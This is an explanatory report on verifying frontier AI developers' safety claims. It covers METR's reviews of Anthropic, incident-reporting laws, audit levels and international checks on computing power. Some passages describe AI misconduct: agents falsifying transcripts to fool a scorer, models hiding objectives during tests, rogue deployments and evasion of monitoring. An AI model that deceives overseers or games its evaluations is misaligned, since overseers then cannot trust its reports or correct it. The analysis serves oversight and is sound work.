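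Outsiders can attempt a similar calculation from public statements. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this that researchers had become more than twice as productive, if the code was as good as before, but others at METR disagreed.

### More access and more redactions

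The terms of METR's work changed several times:

| METR publication | What METR had access to | What companies could do to the text | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report | Unredacted report, written answers, staff | Review it before publication | None |
| May 2026, automated research | Extra documents, written answers | Redact or veto | None |
| May 2026, four developers | Internal models and their raw reasoning, company data | Redact their own information or withdraw | Some details |
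| 20 October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the report | Redact or veto | None |
| 5 November 2026, acceleration | Internal report and data, about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but each could withdraw without public notice before agreeing to disclose its information, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had withdrawn because METR found something alarming.

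On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. In September or October, Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

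Five days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under the older, more restrictive terms. The review was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

METR staff worked on the acceleration assessment from 12 August to 29 October, using benchmark results for unreleased models and internal data on training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic's redactions removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers cannot check the reasoning that led it to attribute most of the acceleration to AI.

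Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, since a detailed account of what had accelerated the research could help competitors do the same. But the same information would also help the public decide how urgent the risk is. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

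A second evaluator could review the private evidence and make its own estimate without knowing METR's. If the two agreed, readers would have more reason to trust the result, and Anthropic would not have to publish its methods. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some power over the company, can also demand an outside review of the risk reports, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

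### METR's independence

Anthropic chooses METR but does not pay it, whereas the factories in Gujarat both chose and paid their auditors. Anthropic does give METR free use of its models, which METR needs for its analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

METR's need for access is a more serious problem than money. METR's wish to stay on good terms with companies affected its report on the four developers, as it did its later work at OpenAI. METR says it pushed back on relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

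METR and Anthropic also have personal ties. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, was one of Open Philanthropy's heads at the time. This connection is several years old, and the sum is small compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

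METR's defenders can point out that it published its criticism of the staff survey and its statement that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold, though both were unwelcome to Anthropic. METR also discloses the terms of its reviews, so readers can see when a company had a veto.

Even so, METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in the pilot, in the Opus 4.6 review and in both reviews of automated research. An honest reviewer would accept these ratings if the risks really were low, but a lenient reviewer would accept them too. METR has not yet said publicly that Anthropic rated a catastrophic risk too low. Its detailed criticisms are therefore better evidence of its independence than its final verdicts.

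### What behavioural tests can establish

Even a fully independent evaluator has to deal with models that may act differently in a test. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no amount of behavioural testing can establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one throughout the tests produces the same results as a model that never had one. The paper accepts that tests can show what a model is able to do and measure its biases.

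Probability theory makes the argument more precise. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a probability p that a model has a hidden harmful objective, and a probability h that such a model would pass every test. If a harmless model always passes, the probability of a hidden objective after a pass is

p × h / (p × h + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10 percent. If the model would certainly hide its objective, h is 1 and the answer stays at 10 percent, so the evaluator has learned nothing from the tests. If the model would succeed in hiding it only one time in five, the answer falls to about 2 percent. Tests can therefore lower the estimated risk considerably, as long as there are separate reasons to believe that the model is bad at hiding its objective.

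Anthropic argued in 2025 that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but pointed out that behaving well in a test may be simple, and that training could make it a habit that requires no written reasoning. Anthropic's argument also weakens as models improve, and the UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

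Researchers can test their detection methods by training a model to misbehave and asking others to find the problem. Anthropic cited successful trials of this kind in the pilot report. METR replied that the planted behaviours were broad and easy to trigger, so the trials gave little evidence about whether the methods would catch rarer or subtler ones. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training has taught models to do well on those benchmarks.

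Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to look inside the models. One method is a *linear probe*, a simple statistical test of a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and raised false alarms on 1 percent of honest ones. Probes would still be hard to use where deception is rare, because most alarms would be false. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, checking 100,000 answers would produce about 97 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

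Evidence from ordinary use avoids some of these problems, as road tests did with Volkswagen. METR gave it considerable weight for Opus 4.6, although a model could also behave well in ordinary use while waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm. Outsiders have no such evidence for the model Anthropic calls Model 2. In August, Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had not put it through the full set of pre-release tests and did not plan to release it.

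## Laws and agreements that require reports and audits

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic invited it to. Three American states and the European Union now have laws that require frontier developers to report on their models. One of the states, Illinois, will also require an outside audit every year. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors.

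### What the laws require

California acted first. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. That is about 30 times the estimate for DeepSeek's V3. The heaviest duties fall on *large* frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must:

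- publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe
- summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and state how far outside evaluators were involved
- send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months
- report "critical safety incidents" to the state

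The final version of New York's RAISE Act, set out in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows the California law. According to DLA Piper (2026), Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also closely follows the California law, except in its audit provisions. The EU AI Act has comparable rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

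| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required | Without undue delay |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | None routinely, but the European Commission can test models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
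| Protection for staff who report omissions | Special rules for safety staff | General state law | Confidential channels and whistleblower rules | EU whistleblower directive |
| What it tests | Neither correctness nor completeness | Neither | Mainly correctness | Potentially both |

The California and New York laws punish false reports but do not assign anyone to check for them. Both ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. Companies may redact what they publish, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

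Earlier versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were stricter. Amendments to SB 53 removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Amendments also lowered the maximum fine from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million.

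### Incidents that developers need not report

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is one of four events:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
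3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of its best model if nobody had been hurt. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, no injuries or damage on that scale were reported, so only the rule on deception could apply. Some of those agents falsified their transcripts to fool a scorer, but OpenAI could argue that this did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic would not have to report that its contractor platforms went a year without bioweapon filters, because it found no resulting harm. By contrast, the federal order on driverless cars can require a report when a robotaxi damages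 only a lamp post.

An incident record can therefore be legally complete and still omit most of what a reader would want to know. California and New York also exempt the incident reports from public records requests. They will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively, so a journalist who learns of an incident cannot check whether the company reported it.

Both laws allow members of the public to report incidents, which gives the state a source that the developer does not control. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

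California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York gives them 72 hours, but the clock can start earlier, as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't delay the deadline by postponing its official conclusion. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

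### Employees who report omissions

Employees are often the only people who know what a report left out. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a *covered employee* who discloses a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

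SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices an unreported incident has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53's protection also applies only to disclosures made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not cover what an employee tells journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

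The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law. Illinois gives employees confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers violations of the AI Act. It also protects contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press after the authorities have failed to act.

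### Europe's power to test models

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission more ways to check a report than any of the state laws give state officials. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must tell the Commission's AI Office about serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice promise to send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Act has separate incident rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

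The Commission can demand documents and fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It can also require access to a model to test it, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. If the danger is serious enough, it can have a model withdrawn from the market. For an AI model, withdrawal is the nearest equivalent to losing a permit, which Cruise feared far more than any fine.

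A scientific panel advises the AI Office and can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model, which may lead to an investigation. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). With the panel, the Commission is less likely to hear about a problem only from the developer. But the experts still need a reason to suspect a model, and the Commission tests whether a developer's reports are complete only when it uses its powers.

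### An alleged breach of SB 53

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can have broken them yet. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI denied this. It said its framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could.

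The dispute exposes a weakness in all three state laws. Each company writes the framework it must follow, and a vague or modest framework is easier to comply with. Auditors in Illinois will face the same difficulty. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the annual check there as a compliance audit. Such an audit can reveal that a company broke its promises, but it may miss a risk that the company never promised to address.

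### Fines compared with revenue

Lying is unprofitable only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of discovery, is at least as large as the gain from lying. RAISE's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. For the smallest company that RAISE counts as large, the maximum fine is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue.

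Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size would lose 1 percent of a quarter's revenue, or $170 million, by reporting an incident frankly. With a fine of $1 million, hiding the incident would be more profitable even if discovery were certain. States could count several violations, for example if the company hid the incident, made a misleading statement about it and also broke its own framework. The maximum fines would then be $3 million in California and $7 million each in New York and Illinois. They total $17 million, a tenth of the loss the company would avoid by hiding the incident.

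The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of annual revenue, is much higher. It would be about $2 billion if the developer earned $68 billion a year. Honest reporting would then make financial sense if the chance of discovery were at least one in 12, assuming that the Commission imposed the full fine, which regulators rarely do. In California and New York, frontier developers below the $500 million threshold also have to report incidents, but the main fines apply only to large developers.

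### Investors and attorneys general

Other laws can make a false safety claim far more expensive. When a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if this document misstates something important to investors or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares may also be liable, unless they investigated with reasonable care.

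Anthropic's offering in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If a safety statement in an offering of that size proved false and the shares fell 10 percent below what buyers had paid, the buyers could claim up to about $8 billion. The company could reduce this by showing that the shares had fallen for other reasons. Section 11 of the US Securities Act, which covers some omissions as well as false statements, may therefore give companies a stronger reason to be candid than the AI laws do. It may help explain why Anthropic warned in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated research.

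However, securities law protects investors, and an incident can matter to public safety without affecting profits. Section 11 also does not apply to system cards or risk reports outside the filing. Investors can sue over those under another rule, but they must show that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly. A rating such as "very low risk" is also an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine it.

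State attorneys general can sue companies under laws against deceiving consumers. In October 2026, several sued over safety claims about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Their allegations are unproven, but such cases can produce evidence because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, as the Post Office claimants in Britain found with the Horizon software.

### The White House accord

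On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks in the two-page text:

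1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines either until the companies met a White House task force in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

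| What each company should have | Due |
|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team of its own | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by the independent board committee (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will apply. The auditors have no set date to finish, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

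Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord has a larger gap because it does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does omit what she lists.

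### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how hard the auditor looked. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to make this clear:

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors get access to | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model with safeguards on or off, its written reasoning, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, anything hidden on purpose |
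| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Years, several million dollars a year | The inner workings of all models, training data, internal messages, any process they choose to examine | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
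| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of cheating |

At AAL-1 the auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. They can conclude, for example, that they found no sign of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. At AAL-2 they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. That check would have revealed the difference between Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick. An AAL-2 audit can also expose a company that published only its best results, but the auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

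Auditors need AAL-3 to check fully whether a company's reports are complete. At this level they account for the company's computing power, so they could notice a large training run that nobody had mentioned. AAL-4 is meant to produce conclusions that even a hostile government could accept. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

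The cost estimates are rough, but even several million dollars a year would be a tiny expense for a company that earns $17 billion in a quarter. Giving auditors access is harder, because it exposes trade secrets and model weights that others might steal. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Under METR's agreement with four developers, however, a company could withdraw without the public finding out.

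They also warn against judging a whole company by one of its products. For example, an audit of the public version of Claude could have found Anthropic's filters working while they were switched off on the contractor platforms.

### Who accredits, chooses and pays the auditors

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law, but argues that the law requires an audit by a profession that does not yet exist. METR and a few similar groups can test models, but they are small. Accounting and security firms have more staff and long experience of checking controls, but few people who understand how a model might hide its abilities. Desai argues that an audit needs both kinds of expertise, and that neither kind of firm is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

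California's bill SB 813 would require a state agency, by 1 January 2028, to certify independent organisations as qualified to test frontier models. The Assembly gave the bill final approval on 30 August 2026, and the governor had until the end of September to sign or veto it. His decision is unconfirmed.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors supervised by a non-profit whose standards the government would approve. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. The board inspects some of accounting firms' audits and can bar a firm from the work. These inspections resemble the backchecks in Gujarat. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, so they too have an interest in the outcome.

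A supervisor of this kind does not change who hires the auditor. Developers hire their own auditors under the Illinois law and the White House accord, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Companies have practical reasons for wanting to choose their auditor. An auditor needs months to learn how a developer works, and one that serves several developers could pass one's secrets to another. A company may also reasonably refuse to show its model weights to an unfamiliar auditor with poor security.

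Critics disagree on how far to change this arrangement. Desai would keep it but make auditors disclose their business ties, publish their methods and submit to outside review. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They say someone other than the audited company must fund audits at AAL-3 and above.

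New York already has a way to collect such money. The RAISE Act requires large developers to share the cost of the state office that enforces the law. The developers do not choose the office's staff and cannot switch to another office if they dislike its findings. A legislature could fund audits with a similar levy and assign the auditors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

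## Checking declared computing power between states

No government can order a rival state to open its data centres. If two rivals agreed to limit their AI development, each would have to start from what the other declared, as nuclear inspectors do. No such agreement exists, but researchers have worked out in some detail how the two sides could check each other's declarations. Their methods are proposals and small prototypes that no one has tested against a government determined to cheat.

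### A hypothetical declaration

Suppose two states agree to declare every model they train with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law, and to put each one through agreed safety tests before wide use. They also agree to declare every site with at least 5,000 AI chips. The declarations have four parts:

| What each state declares | How the other could check it |
|---|---|
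| Where its large data centres are and how many chips they hold | Visits, cameras, satellite pictures, electricity use |
| What the chips computed | Devices on the network cables, power meters, repeating part of the work |
| How each model did in the safety tests | Sealed hardware that shows which model took the test |
| That it has no other large data centres | Chip makers' sales records, whistleblowers, intelligence |

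Baker and colleagues point out that a state that wanted to cheat would target the weakest check. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a false entry at a declared site but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site, the state will build a hidden site.

The location and number of chips are the easiest parts of a declaration to check. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure nobody removes them. Future chips might report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres per millisecond and has to go there and back, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is no more than 600 kilometres away. But the chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone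 who extracted that key could have another machine answer in the chip's place.

### Why researchers count chips

Developers need computing power, data and algorithms to train a model. Anyone can copy data and algorithms onto a disk and hide them, but chips are easier to control because they are physical objects, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track the chips from the factory.

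Large numbers of chips also use a lot of electricity. DeepSeek's disputed figures for its V3 model imply that each chip performed about 340 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 82 million chip-hours, or 38,000 chips running for 90 days. Each chip draws about 700 watts, and the servers and cooling roughly double that. The site would need about 50 megawatts, enough for about 40,000 American homes.

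Satellite images can show power lines and cooling equipment on that scale, but they may not distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret data centres.

### What a chip count misses

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that needs 38,000 chips today would need about 4,700 in three years. The site would then fall below the 5,000-chip limit, and the training run below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The two states could lower their limits, but would have to inspect many more sites. They might also have to include gaming hardware because, according to Harack and colleagues, the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

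A state could also spread its chips across several sites. Eight sites with 4,900 chips each would together have enough computing power for the forbidden run, and none would appear in the declaration. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but Harack and colleagues assume developers will largely solve this problem.

Finally, inspectors who have counted every chip still do not know whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or training a secret model. They could keep accounts of chip-hours, much as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium:

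unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of verified work

A site with 100,000 chips can supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can verify 95 percent of its work, 10.8 million chip-hours remain unverified, and a cheat would need almost two years to accumulate enough for the forbidden run. At a site with a million chips, the unverified 5 percent is 108 million chip-hours, enough for the run within 90 days.

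Even complete and accurate declarations of computing power would not cover every danger. Baker and colleagues' methods apply to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and the researchers acknowledge that a powerful model, once trained, might be dangerous when run on far fewer chips.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Each is meant to work independently, so that if one misses something, another can catch it.

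1. **Security features in the chips.** Chips would log traces of the programs and models they run. This could expose a false account of almost any computation on those chips. Some of the features are already common, but states may have to replace insecure chips, and neither side may trust the other's suppliers.
2. **Network taps.** Devices on the cables between chips would record the data they exchange, and analysts would compare it with the declared work. A training run disguised as customer service would produce the wrong traffic. Engineers could add some kinds of tap to existing chips, but they have not yet solved how to verify a whole workload from its traffic.
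3. **Analog sensors.** Power meters and similar instruments would estimate how hard the chips worked. If the declared work does not add up to that total, the chips did something else as well. These sensors could also go onto existing hardware, but small violations would disappear in the margin of error.
4. **Whistleblower programmes.** Employees could report any kind of violation, including a hidden site, through a confidential channel. States could set this up soon. It would work less well if only a few loyal people knew the secret.
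5. **Interviews.** Inspectors would question staff and look for contradictions between their accounts. This needs little preparation either, but some people lie well. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them.
6. **National intelligence.** Spies and intercepted messages can reveal hidden sites and false declarations without the other state's cooperation. Governments already do this, but they may be unable to show their evidence to anyone else.

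If the six layers were independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss one violation in 64. In practice, several could fail together. A project with a small, loyal staff could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The first three layers rely on equipment inside buildings that the inspected state controls. Baker and colleagues expect states will probably be able to get around these three until researchers make substantial progress.

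### How the main studies compare

The three studies agree on most of the available methods but differ on how far to rely on each:

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New security features in AI chips | Need better protection against tampering | Could reveal the most, but pose severe security problems | Would take years, with no obvious solution to some problems |
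| Devices outside the chips | One design could be ready for existing chips in under two years | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain | Might take only months of focused work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Likely to be effective | Almost ready, but of uncertain effectiveness | Quick to set up, but too unreliable to support an agreement alone |

Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors access can often replace verification technology. Among other measures, they propose limiting how much data can flow between groups of, say, 128 chips. When many chips train one model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of corrections takes about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a page of text takes a few kilobytes. A slow connection would therefore let the chips run a model that answers questions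 but make it very hard to use them in a large training run. Inspectors could check the limit by examining the cables, without seeing the code. Better methods of long-distance training would make the limit less effective by reducing the data chips need to exchange.

Harack and colleagues rely more on software than on human inspectors, who may remember secrets they see. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI weapons, which move around and are kept secret by armies. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verifiable even if needed very soon, provided that states let inspectors in.

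The three studies are not independent of each other, because Scher also worked on the Oxford study, and Miles Brundage worked on both that study and Baker and colleagues' report.

### Repeating part of a training run

Power meters can show that a data centre was busy, but not that it trained the declared model on the declared data. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to test this, and later studies build on his work. An inspector repeats a small part of the training and compares the results:

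1. During training, the developer regularly saves a *snapshot*, a copy of the model's weights at that moment. It sends the inspector a cryptographic hash of each snapshot and of the data and code it used. The inspector cannot reconstruct the weights from a hash.
2. The inspector chooses some *segments* at random. A segment is the training between one snapshot and the next.
3. The developer gives the snapshots, data and code for those segments to a computer cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks them against the hashes.
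4. The cluster repeats each segment and compares the resulting weights with the developer's next snapshot.

If the developer secretly added data about weapons, for example, the repeated segment would end with different weights.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 20 of them, or 2 percent. By the sampling rule that nuclear inspectors use, the number of segments to repeat for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one is

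1,000 × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup>) ≈ 139

The check would use 14 percent of the original computation. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 82 million chip-hours costs about $164 million, and the check would cost about $23 million.

More frequent snapshots make the check much cheaper. If the developer saves ten times as often, there are 10,000 shorter segments, 200 of them false. The inspector then has to repeat 149, which costs about $2.4 million. However, a snapshot of a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 1.4 terabytes, including the training algorithm's working values, so 10,000 snapshots would fill 14,000 terabytes. The dollar figures leave out the trusted cluster, the taps and the inspectors, and nobody has built a full system that would show what those cost.

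If only one of the 10,000 segments is false, an inspector who repeats 149 of them has a 1.5 percent chance of finding it. Missing it could matter, because a small amount of bad data might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

Even when a declaration is honest, a repetition does not match perfectly, because chips can round numbers differently or add them in a different order. The inspector has to allow a margin, and a cheat can try to stay within it. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of recognising data and code designed to make a false run pass. The method cannot detect a second training run that the developer never declared, so inspectors would still need the accounts of chip-hours.

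### Showing which model ran without revealing it

A state might agree to show that it had tested a model, but not to give a rival the weights. One solution is the zero-knowledge proof, which physicists have adapted for inspecting warheads. The developer publishes a hash of the tested model's weights. Whenever the model answers a question, the developer's computer also produces a mathematical proof that those weights led to that answer. Any error in the calculation spreads so widely through the proof that a few random checks will almost certainly find it. The checker never sees the weights and does not have to trust the developer's chips. But producing the proof has so far taken much more computation than producing the answer, which makes the method impractical for large models in everyday use.

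A sealed processor is much faster. It keeps a model encrypted while it runs, so that even the computer's owner cannot read or change it. The processor computes a hash of the model and program, then uses a secret key that the manufacturer built in to sign a statement that this model ran this program and produced this result. Anyone can check the signature. The industry calls this *confidential computing*, and recent Nvidia chips offer it. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, inspected code together and then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data to one another.

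The checker still has to trust the chip and its maker. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements. A Chinese inspector might also suspect that an American manufacturer had kept a copy of the key or built in a secret way around the protection. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

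The Oxford study therefore suggests moving the final check to a neutral data centre that both states build and guard. Each state's data centres would produce hashes of everything they compute, either in sealed processors or with simpler devices on the network. The state would later send selected data to the neutral site, where computers would check it against the hashes and run the other state's tests on it. Only the results would leave the building. The tests would stay secret too, to prevent contamination and because some questions might contain dangerous knowledge about weapons.

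Simpler devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two states could make them together or inspect them more thoroughly. The states would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with a device or run a cable around it.

### Prototypes in 2026

Anthropic has built part of such a system for its own security, because it feared that sophisticated attackers might secretly modify a model after training. Its *Previous goals* describes a plan to develop "provable inference" by 30 September 2026. Inference means running a trained model, and the aim was to sign each output in a way that ties it to a particular set of weights.

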